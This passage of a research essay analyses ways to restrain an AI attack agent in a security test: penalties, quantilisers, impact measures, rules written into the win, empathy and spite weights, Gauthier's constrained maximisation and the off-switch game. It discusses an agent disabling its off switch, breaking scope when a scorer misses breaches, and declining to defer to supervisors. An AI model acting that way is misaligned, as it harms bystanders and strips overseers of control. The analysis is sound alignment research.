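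Strict priority interferes less with the lower aim when the options usually tie on the higher one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give strict priority to a human's instruction to shut down. They want obeying it to matter infinitely more than anything the task could offer. Ordinary utility numbers can't express this, because enough small gains outweigh any finite loss, so their agent has layers of utility and compares options one layer at a time. Most of the time nobody has told the agent to stop, so its options tie on the shutdown layer and it can choose whichever is best for the task. Ties would be rare if the higher aim were avoiding harm, since two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk. Nayebi's five-layer design also depends on how often such ties occur.

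### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that real decision-makers satisfice rather than maximise, meaning that they stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which cannot work out the best plan over all possible futures and have to settle for one that looks adequate.

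Simon was describing limited time and information, not moral restraint. In the example, a satisficer that wants at least a 55% chance of winning accepts both routes A and B. If it picks between them at random, it wins 75% of the time and harms the supplier in half its tests. If it takes the first acceptable route it finds, the harm depends on the order in which it searches. Raising the standard to 70% increases the harm, because only route B is then good enough.

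No standard would accept A and reject B, since B is better at winning. Satisficing makes an agent less likely to search for extreme ways to win, but it doesn't help when the harmful route is easy.

A satisficer might also decide that the surest way to get a good enough result is to build a maximiser. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raises this objection in *New paper* (2015), which announces work by its researcher Jessica Taylor on a more careful version of satisficing.

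### Sampling from what trusted people do

Taylor's 2016 version is the quantiliser. The designer starts with a distribution D over actions, such as how often trusted human testers choose each one. The agent ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the best fraction q of D, and samples from that fraction.

Suppose trusted testers choose A 95% of the time, B 1% and C 4%. With q at 0.1, the agent chooses from the top-ranked tenth of the testers' choices, which consists of B's one percentage point and nine of A's. It therefore chooses B 10% of the time and A 90%, and wins 63% of its tests, compared with about 58% for the testers.

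A quantiliser can choose an action at most 1/q times as often as the testers do, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times theirs. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) writes the limit on its choices as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser chooses action a and D(a) is the probability that the testers do. The testers' expected harm is about 0.011, so the quantiliser's can be at most about 0.11 when q is 0.1. Its actual expected harm is 0.101.

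The designer doesn't have to list harms or assign penalties to them to get this guarantee. It covers even harms nobody thought of, provided the testers rarely cause them. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with an equally strong guarantee does better on the objective.

But the guarantee limits harm only relative to the people the agent learned from. The agent in the example causes about nine times as much harm as they do, and with q at 0.01 it would take route B every time. The choice of testers matters more than the choice of q. If the testers never went through the supplier, the agent never would either, however small q was. A designer who has no trusted people to learn from could start from a uniform distribution, which treats all actions as equally likely, but that distribution would contain no human judgement. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022)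 includes quantilisers with a uniform starting distribution in its results on power-seeking.

Quantilising is more useful when the objective itself is a little wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs from a language model:

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
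| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A maximiser always picks the third output, which has the lowest quality. The unmodified model has an average quality of 0.74. A quantiliser that samples from the top tenth by reward picks the first output 80% of the time and the third 20%, for an average of 0.80. Sampling from the top half raises the average to 0.88, so in this example mild optimisation for reward gives better results than full optimisation or none.

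Developers of language models often use a smoother method, rewarding the model but subtracting a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes this as maximising the expected reward times a weight, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of actions is from the original. The solution multiplies each action's original probability by e^(βw), where β is the weight and w is the action's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the agent starts from the testers' habits, it takes route B about 4% of the time when β is 5, 17% when β is 10 and 81% when β is 20. The limit on how much more often it can choose a harmful action grows exponentially with β, so a modest increase in β can undo the restraint.

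Quantilisers have trouble with long tasks, and Taylor found that they behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilises each step separately with q at 0.1, each step can be ten times as likely as it was for the testers. A harmful sequence of three steps can be a thousand times as likely, and an attack on a network usually takes many more than three. Treating the whole attack as one action avoids this multiplication, but the designer needs to know how often trusted people carry out each complete attack.

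Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated control and game tasks where the measured score differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilisers did better than agents that maximised the score, but in two of the three tasks they did somewhat worse than agents that only imitated the human players.

Quantilising also makes the agent worse at achieving its objective. Suppose the testers' rare 1% choice were a harmless new technique with a 90% chance of winning, rather than a break-in. The quantiliser would still use it only 10% of the time, whereas an agent with a penalty or a side constraint would use it every time. Satisficing has the same problem, because both methods hold the agent back even where there is nothing to restrain. This is a serious drawback for an agent that has to surprise an opponent, because a good defender has probably prepared for what testers usually do.

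### Penalising impact

All the calculations so far except quantilising have assumed that somebody can say what counts as harm. Impact measures try to avoid this by penalising large changes of any kind. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of extra goals that it does not pursue. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could achieve each extra goal after acting with how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. The score for action a is

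R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

where R is the ordinary reward and Qᵢ is the most the agent could then expect to achieve on extra goal i.

The extra goals can be random. In one small grid world, an agent could reach its target faster by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. A crate in a corner gets in the way of many possible goals, so agents with just five random extra goals learned to go around the crate.

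The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise that. In one test, the agent could disable an off switch and carry on to its goal. It left the switch alone under the full method, but disabled it under a version that counted only losses.

This method suits an adversarial objective poorly, because the task is to change the opponent's situation. Checkmate leaves the other player with no legal move that saves the king, and a successful attack gives the agent control over a machine that somebody was trying to protect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that route A changes the agent's abilities by 15%, and route B changes them by 40% because it gives the agent control of the supplier's machines as well as the server. Route A then scores 0.6 −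 0.15λ and route B scores 0.9 − 0.4λ, so the agent chooses A only if λ is between 1.2 and 4. The largest workable λ is little more than three times the smallest, compared with about 2,000 times under a penalty on harm to outsiders, because this measure penalises the authorised attack too.

The designer could choose extra goals that involve only outsiders' machines. Route A would then have almost no impact, and the window would widen again. But somebody would have to decide in advance who the outsiders are, and impact measures were supposed to make that unnecessary.

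Turner and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in their grid worlds. Reaching the target ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing, so finishing the task had the largest possible impact. The reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues also proved that multiplying the reward by some factor requires multiplying λ by the same factor. An impact penalty, like an ordinary one, therefore needs readjusting whenever the value of a win changes.

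The baseline an agent compares its actions with also matters. One version compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke. An attack agent with the same flaw might capture the flag and then wipe the logs that its client needs. Turner and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

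*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) removes some of the guesswork about λ by adjusting it while the agent works. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This limit is easier to choose than an abstract weight, but because it is still a rate, it shares a weakness with the cap on expected harm. If the acceptable rate were 10%, an agent could break into a supplier in one of every ten tests and stay within the limit. The adjustment also works only if somebody notices the bad outcomes, and a victim may not discover a break-in for months.

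### Writing the bound into the win

The bounds described above restrict the agent without changing what counts as a win. A designer can instead define a win to exclude flags taken through the supplier.

The philosopher Bernard Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, separates winning a game from the state of affairs that players try to bring about. In a boxing match, that state is an opponent who stays down for a count of ten. Shooting him through the head would be a very effective way to bring that about, but it wouldn't win the match. To win, a player has to reach the goal by permitted means, and the rules always exclude some of the most efficient means.

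Suits illustrates this with two men travelling to the same town. The quickest road runs through a second town, and a rule forbids them to use it. Smith wants to hear a concert there and would like the rule abolished. Jones is in a race to get there without going through the second town, and he opposes changing the rule because without it there would be no race.

An attack agent could be like Smith or Jones. If it is like Smith, it wants the flag, and the scope of the test is an obstacle. If it is like Jones, it resembles the agent whose goal included a limit from the start. A flag from the supplier's network is worth nothing to it, however valuable a win becomes, so by its own standards it loses nothing when it passes up the 90% route. Only this bound rules out any conflict between restraint and the objective, because the restraint is part of the objective.

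MacRae (2025) distinguishes two ways rules can prohibit cheating. They can forbid it or make it impossible. Suits holds that they do both, because someone who breaks the rules is no longer playing and so cannot win. An ordinary chess engine can't cheat because it searches only legal moves. But nobody can list the legal moves in a network attack, so the agent has to judge which moves are allowed.

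A definition of winning restrains an agent only if the agent wants to win in that sense. Suits wrote in 1967 that a player who cheats to take the pot has changed his end "from winning a game to gaining money" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Out of Bounds*, 2016). Training can produce the same change. Suppose the agent learns to value whatever its scorer records as a win, and the scorer notices a break-in at the supplier with probability p. Route B is then worth 0.9 × (1 − p), which beats the authorised route if p is less than one third. In that case, the agent learns to act like Smith, even if the written rules forbid the break-in.

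*The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from Suits's book *The Grasshopper*, describes an extreme case. Two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, break the rules of every sport whenever they can get away with it. In their last chess match, Ivan makes an illegal queen move, Abdul puts the queen in his pocket, and Ivan rearranges the board and announces checkmate. They are soon fighting with their hands. Once neither accepts the rules, no position on the board counts as a win.

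The definition of a win may also be incomplete. "Captured through the authorised server" might include logging in with a supplier's password that the agent found on that server. To exclude such cases, the designer would have to list harmful acts within the definition, which is no easier than listing them separately. The definition also doesn't account for harm done by permitted means. If route A crashed a hospital's network half the time, it would still be worth 0.6.

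Some rules of a game set a fixed penalty rather than define what counts as winning. Suits noticed that breaking such a rule can be good tactics, as in hockey. An agent that treats its scope as this kind of rule is again weighing harm against its objective. The rule restrains the agent only if breaking it means the agent has not won.

Players and testers also have different reasons for accepting rules. Suits's players accept them because they want to play the game. The security firm's rule is there to protect the supplier, and it would still matter if the test ended early or nobody was keeping score. An agent that respects the scope only because it wants to win properly has no reason to spare the supplier in those cases.

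### The bounds compared

The last column of the table gives the result of the test for deletion in effect, which is whether the agent still prefers the option more likely to win among those the bound does not affect.

| Form of bound | Choice in the example | Win rate | How it fails | Does the objective survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 90% | Harms the supplier every time | Yes, with no restraint |
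| Penalty, λ between 0.3 and 600 | A | 60% | A valuable enough win outweighs it; too high a price stops the agent | Yes, inside the window |
| Cap of 0.1 on expected harm | A 90%, B 10% | 63% | The agent uses up its allowance of harm | Yes |
| Side constraint at 1% | A | 60% | Small risks add up across many acts | Yes |
| Strict lexical priority of no harm | C | 0% | Any risk at all outweighs winning | No |
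| Lexical priority with a tolerance of 0.01 | A | 60% | Too small a tolerance brings back C | Yes |
| Satisficing at 55% | A or B | 60% or 90% | Cannot reject B while accepting A | Partly; the agent ignores better chances |
| Quantilising, best tenth | A 90%, B 10% | 63% | Multiplies the testers' own lapses, more so over many steps | Partly; the agent rarely uses unusual methods |
| Impact penalty, λ between 1.2 and 4 | A | 60% | Penalises the authorised attack as well | Yes, inside a narrow window |
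| Bound written into the win | A | 60% | Gaps in the definition, or a scorer that misses breaches | Yes, with the bound as part of it |

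## Theory: empathy and reciprocity toward an opponent

In the running example, most of the bounds were meant to protect the supplier. A designer might also want the agent to care about the company it is attacking, or to keep agreements with it. Whether this changes anything depends mostly on whether some outcomes are bad for both sides.

### Empathy as a weight on the opponent's payoff

Economists often model concern for someone else as a weight on that person's payoff, and researchers have trained game-playing agents on similar lines. If the agent's own payoff is u and its opponent's is v, the agent maximises

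u + αv

where α (alpha) is how much a unit of the opponent's payoff matters to the agent, compared with a unit of its own. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, calls a player altruistic if this weight is positive, selfish if it is zero and spiteful if it is negative. He keeps it between −1 and 1, so that nobody cares more about an opponent than about themselves.

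Levine points out that the weight is meaningful only if both payoffs are in the same units. For the attack agent, someone would have to decide how large a loss to the company offsets the gain from capturing the flag.

In a zero-sum game, the opponent's payoff is always −u. The agent's score is therefore u − αu, or

(1 − α)u

If α is below 1, this is a positive multiple of the agent's own payoff, so the agent ranks its options exactly as a selfish agent would. With α at 0.9, a win is worth a tenth as much as before, but a 90% chance of winning still scores higher than a 60% chance. If α is exactly 1, every outcome scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one option to another. If α is above 1, the agent tries to lose, so a chess engine with α at 2 would choose the moves most likely to get it checkmated.

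Empathy for the opponent therefore cannot make an agent play a purely zero-sum game more gently, because it doesn't change how the agent plays until it is strong enough to remove the agent's objective.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, reach the same result for matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Their altruistic players add some multiple of everyone's total payoff to their own, but the total is always zero, so this changes nothing. Adding any multiple of the total is equivalent to giving the opponent's payoff a weight below 1, so altruism never makes a player prefer to lose.

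Guilt can still change how someone plays chess, but only if it depends on something besides the result, such as how quickly a beginner loses. The weight α only distinguishes wins from losses.

The zero-sum result also assumes that each lost point hurts the opponent equally. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, take the logarithm of each payoff before weighting it, so a lost point matters more to a player who has few left. Suppose two sides are contesting ten points and the agent can take as many as it likes. With α at 0.5, an agent using the ordinary formula takes all ten, but one using logarithms stops at about 6.7. This kind of empathy restrains the agent even though the total is fixed, but only if there are outcomes between winning and losing. If the attack can only succeed or fail, an agent with α below 1 still maximises its chance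 of success.

Empathy makes winning worth less to the agent, so anything else in its objective carries more relative weight. Suppose that when the agent captures the flag, it gains 1 and the company loses 1, and that the agent's payoff falls by λ for each outsider it harms. With α at 0.8, a win is worth only 0.2 to the agent. It then prefers the authorised server to the supplier's network once λ reaches about 0.06, compared with about 0.3 for a selfish agent. But it also stands down once λ passes 120, compared with 600 for a selfish agent. The designer could get the same behaviour by leaving out the empathy and multiplying λ by five.

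### A contest with shared losses

Most real conflicts destroy things that neither side gets to keep. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that the agent can attack all-out, make a limited attack or surrender:

| Option | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 0.5 | Score with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out attack | 3 | −10 | 3 | −2 | −12 |
| Limited attack | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
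| Surrender | −3 | 3 | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

A selfish agent attacks all-out. The limited attack is better than the all-out attack when 2 − α is more than 3 − 10α, that is, when α is above 1/9. It is better than surrender when 2 − α is more than −3 + 3α, that is, when α is below 1.25. Between those values, the agent chooses the limited attack, so it holds back but still competes.

Empathy can justify restraint here because the limited attack lowers the agent's payoff by only 1 and raises its opponent's by 9, so a weight of α = 1/9 on the opponent's payoff is enough. In a zero-sum game, the agent loses exactly what its opponent gains from any concession, so no concession is worthwhile until α reaches 1, at which point every concession is.

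An agent with α at 0.5 passes the test for deletion in effect. If two options harm the opponent equally, it picks the one that is better for itself, and in a zero-sum contest it plays as hard as a selfish agent. An agent with α at 1.1 would also choose the limited attack in the table, but it would lose zero-sum contests on purpose. A designer who wants the agent to compete in zero-sum contests as well must therefore keep α below 1.

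The table treats the opponent as passive, though. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* reports that when players adjust to each other, a group of altruists can end up with a lower total payoff than a selfish or even a spiteful group, but only if their strategies are unstable.

### Why bystanders need their own term

Caring about the opponent doesn't protect anyone else. Suppose the agent gains 1 from capturing the flag, the company loses 1, and the agent gives the company's payoff a weight of α. The authorised attack then scores 0.6(1 − α), the supplier route scores 0.9(1 − α), and standing down scores zero. The supplier route scores highest when α is below 1 and standing down scores highest when α is above 1, so no value of α makes the agent prefer the authorised attack.

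To change this, the designer has to add the supplier's payoff, b, to what the agent maximises:

u + αv + βb

The new weight, β (beta), serves the same purpose as the penalty λ. It can be large without weakening the agent's objective of beating the company, because that objective doesn't require the supplier to lose.

Concern for the opponent can make things worse for bystanders. If a direct attack might crash the company's server and going through the supplier would not, an agent that cares more about the company has more reason to go through the supplier.

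### Spite

An agent with a negative α gains when its opponent suffers. In a zero-sum game, neither this spite nor mild empathy changes how the agent plays. With α at −0.5, it maximises 1.5u, so it chooses the same chess moves as a selfish agent or one with α at 0.5. Nobody could detect its spite by watching it play such games, and training that rewards only winning them gives it no reason to become less spiteful.

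The difference appears when an option can leave both sides worse off. The table could include a fourth option, in which the agent wrecks everything it can reach, for a payoff of 1 to itself and −20 to its opponent. A selfish agent would never choose this over an all-out attack that pays it 3. An agent with α below −0.2 would, because it would give up 2 of its own payoff to reduce its opponent's by another 10.

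The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI, has examined how a system might come to be like this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hostility to particular groups, as well as the general ill will that a constant negative α describes. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes four ways that training might produce it:

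- Other agents may give way to one that they believe will accept heavy losses to hurt them, so training could favour spite as a form of commitment.
- If developers keep whichever agent outscores its rivals, or train on games where the best move is to harm someone, wanting to do harm is a good guide to scoring well.
- An agent that learns from people may copy their habit of retaliating even when it doesn't benefit them.
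- A habit that was useful in training, such as deterring attacks, may carry over badly to new situations.

The group doesn't claim to know how often these possible mechanisms operate. But anyone who trains an agent to beat opponents creates the conditions described in the second proposal. The group suggests selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance, and replacing zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills. An attack agent can't avoid competition altogether, but its developers could reward it for the flags it captures instead of its lead over other agents.

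The Center on Long-Term Risk is not confident that this would work on a system whose goals have already gone wrong. It also wants agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so developers would need a way to tell deterrence from a desire to cause harm. An agent that others see as less spiteful might also get worse deals from them, although the group expects this effect to be fairly small.

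*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes simple evolutionary models that favour altruism when each side's efforts benefit the other, and spite when they harm the other. An adversarial objective usually puts an agent in the second situation. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes, however, that such models favour neither altruism nor spite if agents cannot observe each other's preferences.

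### When the weight depends on the opponent

People don't seem to give every opponent's payoff the same weight. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. A selfish second player would accept any positive amount, but Levine reports that people frequently reject ungenerous offers. He found that assuming each person puts a fixed weight on opponents' payoffs could not explain both these rejections and the splits people proposed.

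In his model, a player's weight on the opponent is

(a + λa′) ÷ (1 + λ)

where a is the player's own basic altruism, a′ is how altruistic the opponent seems to be, and λ, which here has nothing to do with a penalty, is how much the opponent's attitude matters. Suppose a is 0.3 and λ is 0.5. Facing an equally kind opponent, the player uses a weight of 0.3. Facing an opponent whose altruism looks like −0.9, the player uses −0.1. In the game with shared losses, this is the difference between a limited attack and an all-out one.

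Empathy that depends on the opponent is harder to exploit but less reliable as a restraint. An attack agent might mistake a company's ordinary defence for hostility and stop holding back.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify restraint without assuming that anyone cares about anyone else. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that an agent interested only in its own payoff does better by becoming disposed to keep fair agreements that benefit both sides, even when it could gain by breaking one.

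His central case was the prisoner's dilemma. Here is a version in which two rivals each choose whether to attack, with the agent's payoff first:

| | Opponent holds back | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent scores one more point by attacking, whatever the opponent does. The same is true for the opponent, so two selfish players both attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had held back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, this led Gauthier and others to think that the game reveals something important about morality.

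Empathy solves the problem if α is at least 0.5, because holding back then scores at least as well as attacking, whatever the opponent does. A smaller α is enough if the payoffs are replaced by their logarithms. With 1 first added to every payoff so that none is zero, the condition that Xu and colleagues derive for stable cooperation requires an α of only about 0.26. The requirement is lower because a player who holds back alone is left with very little, and logarithms give that loss more weight.

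Gauthier wanted a solution that works with α at zero. He contrasted two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. A constrained maximiser holds back if it expects its opponent to do the same, and otherwise attacks, as a straightforward maximiser would.

Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines Gauthier's two opposing arguments about agents that can read one another perfectly. One favours straightforward maximisers, because attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Gauthier rejected it because the opponent can see the agent's disposition and will hold back only against a constrained maximiser. Two constrained maximisers get 2 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 against any opponent.

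### How well agents have to read each other

Real agents make mistakes about each other, and Gauthier worked out how many they can afford. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out his condition, which uses three probabilities:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind, while the other sees through it and exploits it.
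- r is the chance that a randomly chosen opponent is a constrained maximiser.

In the table above, everyone gets 1 if nobody cooperates. A constrained maximiser gains 1 each time it cooperates with another and loses 1 each time a straightforward maximiser exploits it, so it expects 1 + rp − (1 − r)q. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 each time it exploits someone, so it expects 1 + 2rq. The constrained maximiser does better when

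p ÷ q > 1 + 1 ÷ r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they have a higher expected payoff than straightforward maximisers only if the probability that two of them cooperate when they meet (p) is more than three times the probability that one is exploited when it meets a straightforward maximiser (q). With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, a constrained maximiser expects 1.3 and a straightforward one 1.2. If q rises to 0.3, the constrained maximiser expects 1.25 and the straightforward one 1.3. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximisers, p must be more than 11 times q.

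The general version scales the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. If mutual restraint is worth C and mutual attack is worth D, the condition is

p ÷ q > (1 − D) ÷ (C − D) + (1 − r)D ÷ [r(C − D)]

The denominator of both fractions contains C − D, the gain from cooperating. The smaller that gain, the better the agents have to be at reading each other.

### Why keep an agreement once the other side trusts you?

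Suppose the opponent trusts the agent and has already committed to holding back. The agent can now get 3 by attacking or 2 by keeping its word. It cares only about its own payoff and already has the trust it needed, so attacking seems to be its best choice.

Gauthier answers that if acquiring the disposition was rational, acting on it is rational too. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, explains that the disposition benefits the agent through the opportunities it brings, not through the choices themselves. Nobody would have trusted a straightforward maximiser, so it would never have got to choose between payoffs of 3 and 2.

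This doesn't fully answer the objection. A country might deter its enemies by being disposed to retaliate with everything it has, even if that would ruin the country itself. The disposition could be well worth having, but if an enemy attacks anyway, acting on it only adds to the damage.

McClennen offers a different reply, which he calls resolute choice. A resolute agent settles on a plan and then prefers whatever action the plan requires, partly because the plan requires it. When it is time to keep its word, it prefers that to attacking. The agent is therefore maximising its preferences among the available actions, though not its preferences among outcomes considered separately, and McClennen thinks it may be misleading to call the agent constrained. He insists that this is individual rationality, because agents who know each other to be rational each do better for themselves by choosing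 this way.

The reply works if the agent has such a preference, but that preference concerns the agent's own actions as well as its payoff. In that respect it resembles the motive against lying that Carlsmith described. A critic can still ask why an agent that wanted only the highest payoff would form it. Developers could try to train the preference into an AI system directly. They would then not need to show that self-interest leads to it, but they would need to know whether the training had worked and whether the preference would last.

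### Mimics and other difficulties

A straightforward maximiser does best when it looks like a constrained one. In Gauthier's condition, good mimics raise q, the chance that a constrained maximiser is exploited. If half the population are constrained maximisers and they recognise and cooperate with each other 80% of the time (p = 0.8), honesty becomes unprofitable once mimics succeed about 27% of the time.

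Gauthier replied that constrained maximisers have a strong reason to get better at detecting mimics, since they lose the benefits of cooperation if they fail. They do, but mimics have just as strong a reason to get better at deceiving them. His argument shows that honesty can be advantageous under certain conditions, but not that those conditions will last.

In a related model, Capraro and Halpern (2016) treat players as "translucent", meaning that a player who decides to defect may worry that the other will sense the change of plan and respond. In the table above, suppose that an opponent notices a planned attack with probability t and, having noticed, attacks as well. Attacking is then worth 3 − 2t, so holding back is better if t is above one half. This explains cooperation without any special disposition, because the player is avoiding a plan that would probably fail. McClennen says much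 the same of a game in which both players can keep revising their announced moves until neither wants to change. Someone who cooperates there is still a straightforward maximiser, and a more effective one than a player who doesn't.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but argues that the model still fails as an account of strategic choice. In his view, it may apply only to a single agent entering a population of people who follow fixed rules. This matters because the condition above treats r as given. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, constrained maximisers do better only if they already make up more than a third of the population. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose, and the members of a population that starts below a third have no reason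 to become more cooperative.

Gauthier's agreements also leave out anyone who has nothing to offer. The supplier in the running example doesn't know the test is happening and can neither reward nor punish the agent, so a constrained maximiser has no agreement with the supplier to keep. An opponent too weak to fight back may be in the same position.

### When reciprocity has something to work with

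In a single zero-sum contest, no deal can benefit both sides, because any deal that gives one side a better expected result than fighting gives the other a worse one. A constrained maximiser keeps only agreements that benefit both sides, so it fights as a straightforward maximiser would. In Gauthier's condition, the required ratio of p to q grows without limit as the gain from cooperating, C − D, shrinks to zero.

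Repeating a zero-sum contest doesn't by itself give the opponents a reason to reciprocate, because a series of zero-sum games is still zero-sum. Reciprocity requires a loss that both sides can avoid. Repeated contests often have one, since each round of fighting can damage equipment or make the next round more expensive for everyone.

Suppose that every round has the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, and that after each round there is a fixed chance of another. The opponent holds back until the agent attacks, and from then on always attacks. The agent gets 2 in every round if it holds back, or 3 once and 1 in every later round if it attacks. Holding back is at least as good for the agent as attacking if the chance of another round is at least one half, even if the agent has no empathy and no disposition to keep agreements.

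This restraint breaks down if both sides know which round is the last. A straightforward maximiser has no reason to hold back in the final round, so its opponent has no reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the start. McClennen notes that both of Gauthier's kinds of agent can be expected to play tit-for-tat in a repeated dilemma, copying the opponent's previous move. They differ in the last round of a series with a fixed end, when only a constrained maximiser will cooperate, and only if it expects its opponent to be one too.

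Fear of escalation can restrain a selfish agent even in a single encounter. In the game with shared losses, suppose an all-out attack might provoke a retaliation that lowers the agent's payoff by 10. If the chance of retaliation is 20%, the all-out attack is worth 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 on average, so the agent prefers the limited attack, which is worth 2. If the opponent's ability to retaliate weakens and the chance falls to 5%, the all-out attack is worth 2.5 and the agent chooses it.

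### Restraint valued for itself

An agent with α at 0.5 would also choose the limited attack when the chance of retaliation is 20%, so its behaviour there looks the same as a selfish agent's. The two come apart when the situation changes:

| Situation | Selfish agent | Constrained maximiser | Agent with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation has a 20% chance | Limited attack | Limited attack | Limited attack |
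| No retaliation, but the opponent is keeping an agreement | All-out attack | Limited attack | Limited attack |
| No retaliation and no agreement | All-out attack | All-out attack | Limited attack |

Only the agent with empathy would hold back even if it gained nothing by doing so. The selfish agent holds back only while doing so benefits it. The constrained maximiser holds back somewhat longer, because it keeps an agreement after the reason for making it has gone, but it shows no restraint toward anyone it has no reason to make an agreement with. To find out which kind of restraint an agent has, its developers would have to remove the threats and rewards and see what it does when it doesn't suspect they are watching.

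An agent that values restraint for its own sake can still abandon it if the gain is large enough. Suppose the all-out attack is worth 12 to the agent instead of 3, and still reduces the opponent's payoff by 10. The agent now prefers the limited attack only if α is above about 1.11, and with a weight that high it would lose zero-sum games on purpose. No level of empathy would make it both hold back here and play to win at chess. To do both, it would need a rule that excludes the all-out attack whatever the attack is worth.

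## Theory: whether the agent will let itself be stopped or overruled

An agent that spares its opponent or keeps an agreement still decides for itself when to hold back. But a supervisor who calls off an attack needs the agent to stop even when it calculates that it should continue. Some researchers try to achieve this by giving the agent a reason to trust the human's judgement, and others by changing what the agent gains from avoiding a stop.

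### Doubt as a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a maximiser that willingly defers to a human. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to either let it act or switch it off. The agent and the human want the same thing, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 0.4 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting yields 0.7, because the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. If the human errs at a rate e, waiting yields

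0.7(1 − e) − 0.3e = 0.7 − e

so waiting beats acting when e is below 0.3.

The agent does better by waiting for a human's decision only if the human's error rate, e, is lower than the agent's own chance of being wrong. If the action is worth +1 when good and −1 when bad, and is good with probability p, acting yields 2p − 1 on average and waiting yields p − e, so waiting is better when e is below 1 − p. An agent that is 99% sure of its plan defers only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. An agent that is certain the action is worth +1 expects 1 − e from waiting, so it loses by deferring if the human ever errs.

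This kind of deference therefore weakens as the agent learns. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) calculates how quickly this happens for an agent whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human in the model errs more often when the stakes are small, and a parameter β sets how often. With β at 1, the human approves an action worth +1 about 73% of the time and one worth +3 about 95% of the time. The agent defers as long as μ is within σ²/(2β) of zero. When σ and β are both 1, μ must be within 0.5 of zero. If the agent gathers enough evidence to halve σ, μ must be within 0.125 of zero.

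An agent with a fixed objective has, by definition, no doubt about what it wants, and the result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues depends on that doubt. Hudson (2026) adds in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the result applies only to an agent that is already trying to satisfy the human, and that nobody yet knows how to build one.

The agent can still be unsure of the facts. An attack agent may not know who owns a server, whether the company has authorised the attack, or whether the flag is a decoy, and a supervisor may know all of these things. But a fact gives the agent a reason to ask only if it matters to the objective. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that a server is within its scope, and that its attack would certainly succeed:

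- If any flag counts as a win, the owner of the server is irrelevant and the agent doesn't ask.
- If a flag from outside the scope is worth 0, attacking yields 0.7 and asking yields 0.7(1 − e), which is never more.
- If a flag from outside the scope is worth −1, the numbers are the same as in the off-switch game, and the agent asks when the supervisor errs less than 30% of the time.

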